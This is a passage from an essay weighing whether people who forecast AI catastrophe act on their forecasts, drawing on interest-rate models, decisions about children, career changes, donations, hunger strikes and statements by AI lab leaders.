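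Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI is mostly bullish. They told him to buy Nvidia shares, which he did, and to get a job at Anthropic for the stock, which he didn't. Some recommend options that pay only if the whole stock market rises sharply. Yglesias argues that their underlying claim that AI will rapidly become far more capable matters more to an investor than the chance of extinction that follows from it, and that the opposite view is that AI is a bubble.

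Cowen dismisses such holdings as easy bets, because shares tend to earn a normal return even when their owner's reasons for buying them are wrong. "It is your shorts," he writes, that "reveal your true soul." That is a fair objection to Nvidia shares, which millions of people own, but not to the options Yglesias mentions, which expire worthless if the market rises only at its usual rate. People who buy those options are risking money on their belief that AI will transform the economy, though this doesn't show that they expect it to kill them.

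In his 2026 post, Cowen suggests that people don't buy the puts because "deep down" they realise that AI won't be so bad. That amounts to accusing them of belief in belief. His earlier Marginal Revolution post, *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), lists ten replies he had heard and thought wrong, including "I don't know how to short the market" and "If the world is ending soon, what do I need money for?" He finds it suspicious that people who readily master subjects as varied as bed nets and asteroids never offer to study finance. That is a little suspicious, but his own list also contains evidence that many of them simply don't know how to make these trades and have never thought they would be worthwhile.

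### What interest rates show about investors

Cowen also treats market prices as a test of predictions of doom, and says they offer "zero support". Share prices are a poor guide because, as Chow and colleagues point out, the prospect of AI-driven growth may raise them while the prospect of extinction lowers them. Even the effect of growth is uncertain, because it raises both future profits and interest rates, and higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

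Interest rates are easier to read, because Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that both prospects should push them in the same direction. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. If fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer more. In the standard model, the real interest rate is roughly

impatience + (γ × expected growth) + annual risk of extinction

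so each percentage point of annual extinction risk that investors expect should add about one point to the rate. Growth of 30% a year, which the three economists take as their benchmark for AI that goes well, would add tens of points.

In the 2023 post that first made the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of such AI within ten years. Halperin still read markets in much the same way in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded that March. He gave the 30-year real rate as 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the normal historical range. He thought this showed that markets did not confidently expect explosive growth soon, though they might expect a more ordinary boom.

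The model allows a similar check on extinction. If investors as a whole saw a 50% chance of it every 20 years, that alone should add about 3.5 points to the rate, more than the entire 2.75%. Hubinger's 1% a year is low enough to be consistent with that rate. So investors in general don't seem to share the more extreme forecasts, but we can't tell from the rate whether they share the milder ones.

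A low interest rate is even weaker evidence about what any particular person who predicts catastrophe believes. Suppose investors with 2% of the world's savings expected an annual risk of 3.5%, and everyone else expected none. The average, weighted by savings, would be 0.07%, far too small to notice in the bond market. If you trust markets to be well informed, a low rate is a reason to doubt these investors' forecast, but not to doubt that they believe it.

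The link between AI and interest rates is also more complicated than it first looked. Chow and colleagues' evidence mostly concerns growth. They used data on inflation-linked bonds and three decades of professional forecasts from 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth goes with higher real rates. Nobody can collect similar data on extinction, so for that they rely on theory and on studies of how people save when they expect to die early. The 2026 version of their paper also allows for uncertainty, as Andrews and Farboodi (2026) explain in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. If investors become less sure how well off they will be, they may save more as a precaution, which pushes rates down.

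Andrews and Farboodi studied how American government bond yields, the interest rates at which the government borrows, changed around the dates of 30 major AI model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

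This is the opposite of what the original argument predicts. Taken literally, the standard model implies that the average release made investors expect either slower growth, by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points a year. It would be strange if faster AI progress had made investors less worried about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations, including that AI profits make government debt safer, and say they can't tell from their data which is right.

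One of these explanations comes from Caleb Maresca, whose earlier model had households competing to own the wealth that AI creates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports his newer model, in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this can happen because the gains go to people who own risky assets. The households whose saving determines the price of safe bonds expect to be worse off, so they save more. If Maresca is right, interest rates could stay low even if bond investors take transformative AI seriously.

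If the professor does expect catastrophe soon, he can still borrow at low rates, because lenders don't share his fears and expect him to be around to repay. If they did share his fears, they would charge enough interest to make borrowing unattractive, and Caplan's argument would be much weaker.

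## Having children

The charge of insincerity is harder to support with children than with money, because a pension is no use to people who die before they retire, while a child who dies at ten has still had ten years of life. Neil Levy counted it as a sign of sincerity that some climate scientists decide against having children. But people who predict an AI catastrophe can have a baby and still really expect the catastrophe, unless they also think a short life isn't worth starting, want something from parenthood that takes decades, or would have to give up work that might reduce the risk.

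### A child's chances

Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction within 20 years at 50%, with the same annual risk throughout. A child born today then has a 0.5^(18/20) chance of reaching 18, or about 54%. The child can expect to live about 13 of those 18 years. This figure comes from adding up the chance of being alive at each moment between birth and 18, which equals (1 − 0.54) / 0.035 at the continuous rate worked out earlier, about 0.035 a year.

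The table gives the corresponding figures for other forecasts, excluding all causes of death except AI. The front-loaded forecast, used earlier, puts 40 of the 50 percentage points in the first five years.

| Forecast of extinction | Chance of reaching 18 | Expected years before 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% within 10 years (Evan Hubinger) | 83% | 16.4 |
| 50% within 20 years, constant risk | 54% | 13.4 |
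| 50% within 20 years, front-loaded risk | 51% | 11.1 |
| 99% within 10 years (the festival professor) | 0.03% | 2.2 |

Someone with the front-loaded forecast has a good reason to wait to have children. If no catastrophe happens for five years and the annual risk then stays at about 1.2%, a child born at that point has an 80% chance of reaching 18. Waiting is easier at 28 than at 39. An outsider would struggle to tell whether someone is waiting for this reason or because they haven't found a partner or a flat.

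Odds like 54% used to be normal, though they sound appalling today. Jurkovic, who wrote *Mourning a life without AI* (2025), no longer expects to raise a family. One commenter on the essay pointed out that around half of all children ever born died before they were 15. The commenter argued that if a 50% chance of losing a child were a good enough reason not to have one, nobody should have had children until industrial times. Under the constant 50% forecast, a child has a 59% chance of reaching 15, slightly better than the historical odds.

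The comparison has two weaknesses. First, children used to die separately, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill them all at once, along with their parents. A couple with four children who each faced a separate 50% risk had a 94% chance that at least one would grow up. If the 50% risk is shared, having more children doesn't raise that chance, which matters to people who want grandchildren. On the other hand, parents who die with their children never have to bury them. Second, most couples in earlier centuries had no reliable contraception, so we can't tell from their having children whether they thought the odds were acceptable.

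### Whether a short life is worth starting

On LessWrong, someone who had always wanted children asked, *Is the AI timeline too short to have children?* The writer feared mourning them from birth, and wondered whether childhood joy depends on hope for the future, which would make even a happy child's happiness false. A parent of a toddler replied that their own childhood joy had been about books and games, and that they hadn't thought about the future at all.

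Julia Wise, a mother who writes about effective altruism, takes a similar view in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024). It feels pretty clear to her that a reasonably happy life that is cut short is better than no life at all. She thinks that even another 5, 10 or 20 years would be very worthwhile for her children. Her older children told her they are glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. They may be biased, and Wise concedes that there isn't good data on how happy children are.

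A self-described antinatalist who commented on Jurkovic's essay thinks it is wrong to create any human life and worse to create one you expect to end early. They argued that nobody sets out to have a child they *know* will die of cancer at ten, and that a child who learned of such a plan would feel like the victim of a cruel joke. Another commenter replied that a child with cancer dies sooner than other children born that day, but in an extinction they all die together. This reply addresses the unfairness of dying before one's peers, but not the loss of years of life. A third person said they would have wanted to be born even if their parents had known they would die at ten.

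These people could all give the same p(doom) and still disagree about whether to have a baby. A critic who treats having a child as proof that the parents don't believe their own predictions assumes that they share the antinatalist's view of short lives, which Wise does not.

The kind of catastrophe matters too. Wise says her reasoning assumes that the worst case is death rather than dystopia or torture, which she finds very difficult to think about. A person who sees a 5% chance that AI will keep people alive in misery might have a stronger reason to avoid parenthood than someone who sees a 50% chance of a quick death, even though the first person's p(doom) is lower.

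### What people want from parenthood

Nikola Jurkovic thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years, and puts his overall p(doom) at about two-thirds. He had hoped to raise a family in a world similar to our own, but he doesn't expect to get that even if AI goes well. A powerful AI could let him raise children in a simulation of today's world, but he doesn't like the idea of raising "zombies" who feel nothing, and he thinks it would be a crime to make real people live there when they could have been born into a utopia.

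The main objection in the comments was that Jurkovic should say he doesn't *want* a family, not that he won't get to have one. The commenter thought Jurkovic had a better than 90% chance of raising children relatively normally if he tried, and pointed out that parents have always raised children for a world unlike their own. They partly disagreed about the forecast, since the commenter put the chance of AI killing his family in the next 20 years well below 1%.

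Jurkovic replied that by "having a family" he meant raising children from birth to 18, which extinction within about 19 years would prevent. He thought he could probably raise a child to the age of one, because he put the chance of doom in the next two years at less than 20%. The definition matters because, under the constant 50% forecast, a newborn has a 97% chance of reaching a first birthday but a 54% chance of reaching an eighteenth. A father in the comments said that if the world ended tomorrow, he would still have loved the two years he had spent with his son.

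Others asked why Jurkovic doesn't wait for the utopia and have children then. One of them plans to do this, and is excited to become a parent once children can have a safe and healthy environment. That person's childlessness partly reflects hope, so it isn't evidence that they expect the worst.

Waiting also carries a risk, because the catastrophe may not come and by then it may be too late to start a family. In the LessWrong thread, one parent asked the worried writer to imagine forgoing children for fear of AI and then seeing no catastrophe. If the risk is 50% over 20 years, that outcome is as likely as not. People who predict catastrophe can therefore have a child for much the same reason they might keep a pension, in case they are wrong.

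The best evidence that Jurkovic anticipates what he predicts may be a thought he had about his winter boots. He writes that he looked at his only pair and thought he would probably never buy another, because the world as we know it probably won't last more than a decade, though he admits that he also lives somewhere pretty warm. If he remembers the moment accurately, it is an example of the unprompted expectation that Yudkowsky wanted the word "belief" to cover. His plans for children are weaker evidence. When relatives ask about them, he begins his answer with "By the time I'd have had kids", which suggests that he would not have had any yet even without his forecast.

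### Children and work on the risk

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, said in the LessWrong thread that the reason he doesn't have a second child is that he came to expect advanced AI sooner. His estimate of the chance that it would arrive by 2040 had risen from 30% to more than 70%, and by the time he wrote he expected it even earlier. He didn't think there was a clear answer for everyone. He thought the decision depended largely on whether a person is working to reduce the risk and whether a child would substantially interfere with that work, as he thought it would in his case.

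Kokotajlo's choice is unusually informative because he already had one child, so he had wanted children at some point, and he says his plans changed when his forecast did. But this is his own account of a private decision, and many parents stop at one child. His second reason, that a child would interrupt his work, also depends on his seeing a way to help. Someone equally sure of catastrophe who saw no way to help would not have that reason.

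Another person who replied was having a baby that year. They had worked for about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and before that at the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches people to reason better. They placed themselves among "approximately the doomiest of doom-forecasters" and offered the baby as an example of acting on what they say. They were defending the view that a childhood is valuable in itself, and they acted on it by having a baby, though a critic might see the baby as a sign that they don't believe in doom.

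A more urgent forecast could still have changed their decision. They said that parents of very young children tend to live in a way that is sustainable for a year or three but not forever. Someone who thinks disaster may well be two years away therefore has a pretty solid argument for not spending those years pregnant or with an infant. Critics can use this prediction to identify which forecasts should deter even people who want children.

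Wise thinks it is legitimate to put a family ahead of work on AI risk, and equally legitimate to put the work first. She is skeptical of theories that parenthood makes people more productive, especially mothers. But she warns that it would be corrosive if people in the field came to treat forgoing children as a sign of dedication. It would also make childlessness less useful as evidence, because some people would forgo children partly to impress their colleagues.

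Wise's own family life has changed only a little. Her children still go to school, but the family travels more, even when that means missing classes, and they got kittens. She admits that when she imagines her children's lives, she mostly pictures college, jobs and "better phones", and finds stranger futures hard to imagine. This looks like a small gap between what she thinks could happen and what she anticipates. Unlike the man with the dragon, she points out the gap herself, and she doesn't claim to be sure that anything stranger will happen.

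### Parents under the nuclear threat

People who defend having children often point out that earlier generations had them under the threat of nuclear war. Wise has a friend whose parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether it was all right to have a child given that risk, and the priest said yes.

A critic who knew only about the birth would not have known that the couple had been afraid enough to consult a priest. Their fear could have been entirely sincere even though they had the child. Russett and Slemrod compared the saving of people who feared war with that of others, but one family can't show whether people who feared war had fewer children. The fact that the friend grew up doesn't show that the priest was right about the odds. The parents' situation also differs from that of someone who expects AI to kill everyone, because they could hope that their child would survive a war.

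C.S. Lewis wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was going to destroy us all, it should find us doing sensible and human things, such as "bathing the children", rather than huddled together thinking about bombs. Wise finds this useful, but says it doesn't do justice to trying hard to prevent the destruction. Lewis's advice is about how to live with a danger you can't do much about, and Kokotajlo doesn't see his position that way.

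Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a small risk shouldn't radically change what people do, and this applies to having children too. An American has roughly a 1% lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, and hardly anyone decides against children because of cars. This is a good argument for a parent who puts the risk from AI this century at 2%, but it doesn't help Jurkovic, because it works only if the probability is low.

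### What surveys say about the reasons

Fear of AI reached many more parents in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, who had just dropped her children off at elementary school when she read the warnings on social media and stopped in the street. Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks people for both their p(doom) and their family plans, so there is no good way to tell whether such fears have affected how many children people have.

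Surveys show that people have many reasons besides AI for not having children. *Over 7 in 10 American Gen Zs Say It's A Bad Time* (International Business Times, October 2026) reported a poll in which most young Americans thought it a bad time to have children. The Miami Herald reported that in an April 2026 Harris poll of 629 adults who didn't want children, or more children, or were unsure, 44% blamed their finances and the state of the world equally. "The state of the world" could mean AI or almost anything else in the news. Oliver (2026), in *Maybe Baby*, recalls a couple who would be happy never to have grandchildren, and who listed AI as a reason along with war, pandemics, climate change and the price of housing.

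Many people without children don't want any. Cohen (2026), in *Most Americans who aren’t having children don’t want to*, looked at a Pew survey that offered childless adults ten possible reasons, and found that the main reason was personal preference, not the environment. Kearney, Wilson and Barson (2026), in *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities*, surveyed nearly 8,000 American adults and had them judge descriptions of imaginary lives. Never-married, childless people aged 25 to 34 thought a good relationship, a fulfilling career, plenty of money and owning a home would each add much more to life satisfaction than children would. If a researcher of that age who worries about AI has no children, AI is only one of several likely explanations.

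It can be just as hard for people who want children to act on a forecast. One person in the LessWrong thread, who thinks people in general probably shouldn't have children, had seen dozens of these discussions and said they always end with people doing what they want and rationalising it afterwards, and that "the genes win this fight 9 times out of 10". If that is even roughly right, people who expect catastrophe and people who merely say they do will have children at similar rates. If, to use invented numbers, 60 in 100 of the first group and 70 in 100 of the second have a child after adopting or professing the belief, learning of a birth should lower a critic's confidence that the parent is sincere from 50% to only 46%.

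Children born before their parents came to expect catastrophe are no evidence that the parents doubt it. The festival professor may have had his children long before he reached 99%. Having another baby now would be much harder to reconcile with his forecast, under which a newborn has a 60% chance of dying before age two.

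## Changing careers, giving money and protesting

Daniel Kokotajlo decided against a second child partly because a baby would interrupt his work on AI risk. He was assuming that one person's work could change the odds for everybody. Someone who expects catastrophe but doubts that they can help prevent it, or who cares mainly about themselves and their family, has little reason to change jobs because of it.

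### What one person's effort is worth

In an invented example, a software engineer could move into AI policy for ten years, earning $50,000 a year less than she does now, and her work would lower the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million. She values her own life at $10 million, meaning she would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Counting only the benefit to her own survival, the lower risk is worth ten cents to her ($10 million divided by 100 million), while the move would cost her $500,000. To break even, her work would have to lower the risk by five percentage points.

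If she cares about 20 friends and relatives as much as herself, the benefit rises to $2.10. If she values all eight billion people alive equally, it rises to $800 million, because she would save 80 lives on average.

Her p(doom) makes surprisingly little difference to whether she should change jobs. Suppose the one in 100 million figure was based on a 50% risk of extinction, and she now thinks the risk is 5%. If her work removes the same fraction of the risk as before, she saves eight lives on average, worth $80 million, which is still far more than $500,000. At either probability, a selfish person should keep the old job, and someone who values everyone equally has a strong reason to leave. So if she stays, that is stronger evidence about whom she cares about and whether she thinks she can help than about how likely she thinks catastrophe is.

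Even a perfect altruist might stay in her job. If a health charity could save a life for $5,000 (also an invented figure), she could donate the $500,000 and save 100 people instead of 80. But if her policy work would lower the risk by one in ten million, moving would save 800. Nobody can measure one person's influence on the risk of extinction well enough to tell which case is hers.

A critic who checks only whether people change jobs can miss other ways they act on their beliefs. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, a discussion among effective altruists from around the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, one participant described several months of worsened insomnia and flashes of dread after coming to expect advanced AI much sooner. They didn't plan to change careers, mostly because they didn't think they could do anything very useful, but they donated to AI organisations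 for the first time and became more interested in efforts to slow AI down.

Even selfish people who expect an AI catastrophe should change how they treat themselves. Another participant wanted to visit some climbing crags while it was still possible, and had stopped buying life-extension supplements because, at 34, they wouldn't notice the effects for decades. Hardly anyone else would notice that they had stopped, so stopping is quite good evidence of what they expect, although people also give up supplements for other reasons.

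### People who changed course

One parent in the same discussion was spending two-thirds of their time in San Francisco for work while their wife and child lived in Boston. They wrote that if they still held their 2019 timeline of 30 years, they would probably be looking to settle in Boston, even if it made them somewhat less productive. This is only one person's account, but unlike most such accounts, it includes when the forecast changed, what the family gave up, and what the person would have done otherwise.

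Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and left in 2024, with about three years of a normal degree still to go. She told Forbes she left because she was concerned she "might not be alive to graduate". According to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, she thinks most scenarios end in extinction, works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and has no plans to return. Someone who gives a 50% chance of extinction within 20 years, at a constant risk, has a 90% chance of surviving three years. Even the festival professor would have given himself a 25% chance of surviving that long. Unless Blair's forecast was close to his, a wish to work on the problem explains her decision better than fear of dying before graduation.

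The rewards of changing careers were less obvious for Guido Reichstadter, who was in his forties and had no research career to advance. *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025) reports that in 2022 he put a 20-year career in the jewellery business on hold and moved from Florida to San Francisco to warn people about advanced AI.

Yoshua Bengio's case is different because he made his name by helping to invent the techniques behind modern AI. Doctorow, who debated him in Montreal, reports that Bengio started LawZero to build safe AI as a public good because he was convinced that AI was about to become much more powerful. Bengio already had about as much standing as a computer scientist can have, and it can't be pleasant to conclude that your life's work is dangerous. At the debate, he described the danger as manipulation and surveillance leading to chaos that threatens civilisation,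 so founding LawZero isn't evidence of a particular p(doom).

### A donor's published accounts

The most detailed record of someone acting on such a forecast comes from Jeff Kaufman, who defended retirement accounts in 2024, and his wife, Julia Wise. They had given away half their income since 2014. In 2025 they gave 81%, or $142,488, and took $72,000 out of ordinary savings to do so (Kaufman, 2026, *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*). They gave more because they thought they were in a critical period for keeping very powerful AI from being disastrous.

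Half their income would have been about $88,000, and giving that much fits a habit that was already more than ten years old. Their fears about AI therefore explain at most the other $55,000 or so.

Kaufman had also taken a large pay cut. Until mid-2022 he worked at a big technology company to donate as much as possible. He now works at a nonprofit, building an early warning system for engineered pandemics. Adjusted for inflation, the categories in his accounts add up to roughly $870,000 in the 2022 edition and $256,000 in the 2026 edition, which suggests the household's income fell by about 70%. Part of the drop may be voluntary, because for a while he had his employer cut his salary, at one point by 75%. The move is less clear evidence that he acts on his beliefs about AI than the donations are, because his cause is pandemics. He does think AI makes that work more urgent, because it gives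 people the kind of advice that once required an expert virologist.

Kaufman also published forecasts before and after he changed course. In 2024 he saw about a 10% chance that AI, war or some other major event would make everything weird within two years. By May 2026 he put the chance of a substantially changed world by 2028 at about 55%, including 10% for futures in which neither he nor his readers are around. While writing the post, he decided that the couple should stop paying into their retirement accounts, which had been getting about $51,600 a year.

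A 10% chance of dying by 2028 wouldn't justify that by itself. In the model used earlier, someone with a 90% chance of surviving to use their savings should cut them by only 3% if γ is 2. Kaufman's decision also depends on his view, which Denkenberger shares, that savings won't matter even if AI goes well. The decision is therefore stronger evidence that he expects AI to transform the world than that he expects it to kill him.

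A reader of *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* commented that people sometimes wonder whether those who warn of imminent AI risk take their own beliefs seriously, and added, "Well, here we go!" The comment is fair, but the donations were a smaller sacrifice than 81% suggests. The couple's net worth rose 18% after inflation because the shares in their retirement accounts did well. If they paid off their mortgage, they would have about $1 million left, and they collect $4,800 a month in rent. Kaufman says they shouldn't give so much that they would be destitute if he turned out to be wrong.

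Another reader asked why the family wasn't getting ready to move to New Zealand or Australia in case of a deadly new disease. Kaufman answered that he can do his work best from Boston, that moving would help in only a small fraction of the bad futures, and that he really likes living in Boston. All three are good reasons. A critic can always find something a worried person hasn't done, so it makes more sense to ask whether doing it would have been worthwhile.

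### Hunger strikes and marches

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop developing the most advanced AI. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, then began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days. Neither company responded, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

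In November 2026 Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic, and 2 December was his tenth day. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) describes the eight conditions he listed, any one of which would end the strike. For example, the company could label all its products "AI might kill everyone", or halt its AI work and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. Callender would also stop if his health fell below limits he had set, or if he decided his time would be better spent on something else.

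The last two conditions are what you would expect from someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe and isn't sure that starving will do it, so they needn't mean that he isn't fully committed. If he would rather die than reconsider, that would show more devotion, but not that he thinks extinction is more likely.

A hunger strike is strong evidence that the striker cares, because few people would endure one for a cause they didn't believe in. But it is meant to be public, so observers can't easily rule out signalling. In the comments on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, a post about Reichstadter, one person suspected that he was striking to "demonstrate fealty" to other radicals in the movement. That may be part of it, but someone who mainly wanted activists' approval could have chosen an easier form of protest, such as holding a sign on Saturdays. The same commenter thought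 hunger strikes only attract attention from people who already agree. Someone else replied that many effective altruists are far too quick to dismiss them as useless.

Most people who expect catastrophe don't take drastic measures. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, describes a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to such measures. The gap is easy to explain for hunger strikes, since they are dangerous and the 2025 ones didn't change what the companies did.

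Low turnout at ordinary marches is harder to explain, because a march takes only an afternoon. Futurism reported that nearly 200 people marched on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026, and that Trazzi, one of the organisers, called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Many people who profess a high p(doom) live within an hour or so of those offices. Some of them may think marches backfire, or worry about their jobs. A selfish believer would stay at home, since an afternoon is worth more than ten cents. But if someone says that they value everyone's life equally, that extinction is likely and that public pressure is the best hope, their absence needs explaining if they were free that day.

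### Who becomes visible

Reporters have much more reason to interview the student who left MIT or the man who stopped eating than an accountant who puts the risk at 30% and hasn't changed careers. Online discussions have the same problem, because people whose plans haven't changed are less likely to answer a question about how their plans have changed. The cases above therefore show that some believers make changes that require sacrifice, but not what proportion do.

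A survey of Harvard undergraduates gives a rough idea of how many people may be missing. *No Fate But What We Make*, from elmerdata.ai, reports that half of them considered the risk of extinction from AI as urgent as pandemics or nuclear war. It also describes students leaving Harvard and MIT over AI as a rare wave, so almost all of that half must have stayed. They could still have been sincere, since someone can call a risk urgent while putting it at 2%, and an undergraduate may think a degree will help them do something about it. To learn how believers in general behave, researchers would need to start with everyone who professes the belief and follow their careers. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

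People who work full time on AI safety are an even more selective sample. Most theologians believe in God, partly because nonbelievers rarely take up theology. AI safety researchers are likewise people who found the danger convincing, or at least interesting, enough to study.

The work can also give them a salary, friends and a reputation, all of which they might lose if they announced that they no longer saw much danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a drive by AI safety groups to convince the public, partly by sponsoring people on social media. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research nonprofit Palisade, appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for a documentary that has had 5.8 million views on YouTube. People can now gain money and attention by predicting catastrophe, though none of this suggests that Ladish is insincere. Somebody whose whole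 social life depends on AI risk could become attached to it, much as Yudkowsky's claimant was attached to being the person who discovered the dragon.

Defenders often reply that many people entered the field before it offered money or status. Nate Soares, for example, left Google in 2014, years before most people had heard of the subject. But this applies to only a minority of the people who work on AI safety today. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Even if all 400 stayed, about 64% of the 1,100 arrived after 2022. The post's newer method gives higher figures for earlier years because it assumes that each organisation always had as many staff as it has now, so it leaves out growth within organisations. The 400 already had paid jobs in 2022, so some of them may also have joined after the field offered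 money.

Early entry is also better evidence of what people believed then than of what they believe now. Someone who joined in 2014 because the arguments convinced them might still be there in 2026 mainly because of their friends. Even when the pay is very low, people can enjoy the company of a small group who think they may save the world.

### More informative career facts

Working in AI safety isn't much evidence of what someone believes unless we also know what else they could have done. Kaufman took a steep pay cut to leave big tech, but a recent philosophy graduate might earn more by joining a safety organisation.

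Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people guided by a belief in catastrophe work in AI safety, and that 10% of those who merely profess the belief do too, because the work is interesting and their friends do it. A critic who is 50% confident that the belief guides someone should become 67% confident on learning that the person works in the field. Learning that someone gave up a better-paid job soon after raising their p(doom) would be much stronger evidence, because the timing makes other reasons for leaving less likely.

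Changes in the other direction would be just as informative, but people collect examples of them less often. If safety researchers leave after coming to think the risk is small, giving up their salaries and some of their friends, that suggests they were acting on their forecast all along. If their estimates fall from 50% to 5% and they carry on exactly as before, the critic should look for another motive, but not too quickly, because the engineer who valued every life equally still had a strong reason to do the work at 5%.

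## Working at an AI lab while expecting danger

Many people who think AI could kill everyone work at the companies building the most capable models, and some founded them. Critics find this harder to excuse than saving for retirement, which doesn't bring a catastrophe any closer. Some critics think the warnings are marketing. Others accept that the warnings are sincere, but disagree about whether the people giving them have a good argument for doing the work or just want other things more than they want to prevent a catastrophe.

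### What lab leaders and their staff say

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the risk that AI goes wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%" in an interview reported by Fortune (2023). By June 2025 his range was 10% to 25%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) that September, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Those figures add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of a middling outcome, so they are probably rough. He also gave no date and didn't say whether "really, really badly" means that everybody dies, so nobody can convert his 25% into an annual risk.

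Amodei's risk estimates have changed little, but his warnings have become more urgent. Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. He still warned against "doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable or thinking about it in quasi-religious terms, and he wanted governments to start with limited rules. By September he was saying "We need to slow down" in a CBS News interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

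Sam Altman's public statements became calmer between 2015 and 2024. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. Six months later he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention the possibility.

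In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it risky to race towards AI that builds improved versions of itself and favoured binding rules to slow everyone down (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI research.

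### Marketing, or a bid for favourable rules

Warnings that a company's models might one day overpower humanity also make those models sound powerful, which could attract customers and investors. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade a few weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and Axios reports that people widely took it for either a blunder or "fear marketing". The warnings didn't keep investors away. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion on 19 November and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

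Warnings can also produce rules that suit the company giving them, because a large company can afford safety tests and lawyers that would ruin a small rival. When Amodei called for regulation on television in November 2025, Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) remarked that this was conveniently the kind of regulation Anthropic could afford. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that Anthropic has concentrated on distant catastrophes at the expense of addressing harm from today's chatbots, and that it used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

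Altman's record fits this explanation better than Amodei's. Altman warned of extinction when he was about to recruit researchers who worried about it, and talked about it less once OpenAI had a popular product and regulators to deal with. But he may have changed his mind.

If predicting extinction helped sell AI, we would expect most companies to do it, but for years the richest ones played down the danger. In 2023, Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Predicting extinction can also hurt a company commercially, because people who believe the prediction may try to ban the product, as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed doing with superintelligence.

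Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, writes that people in this field have been voicing this fear for more than two decades, including when talk of AI sounded like science fiction. He thinks they have "earned the right to be treated as sincere". His main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doesn't run an AI lab, so this history is better evidence of sincerity among the researchers who took up the idea early than in any particular executive.

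Anthropic has also given investors this warning, in a document where exaggeration could cost it money. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) noted in September that the company would soon have to describe the danger to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales. Anthropic wrote in the filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing.

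Anthropic's list of risks is weaker evidence of belief than it looks, because shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to list even risks they consider remote. The list also includes trouble keeping key staff.

A company can advertise a belief that its staff really hold, just as a hospital can advertise that its nurses care about patients. Evidence that Anthropic profits from its reputation for safety therefore doesn't settle whether Hubinger believes his own predictions. To show that he is lying, a critic would need evidence such as a message to a friend in which he calls the danger nonsense.

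### The careful-lab argument

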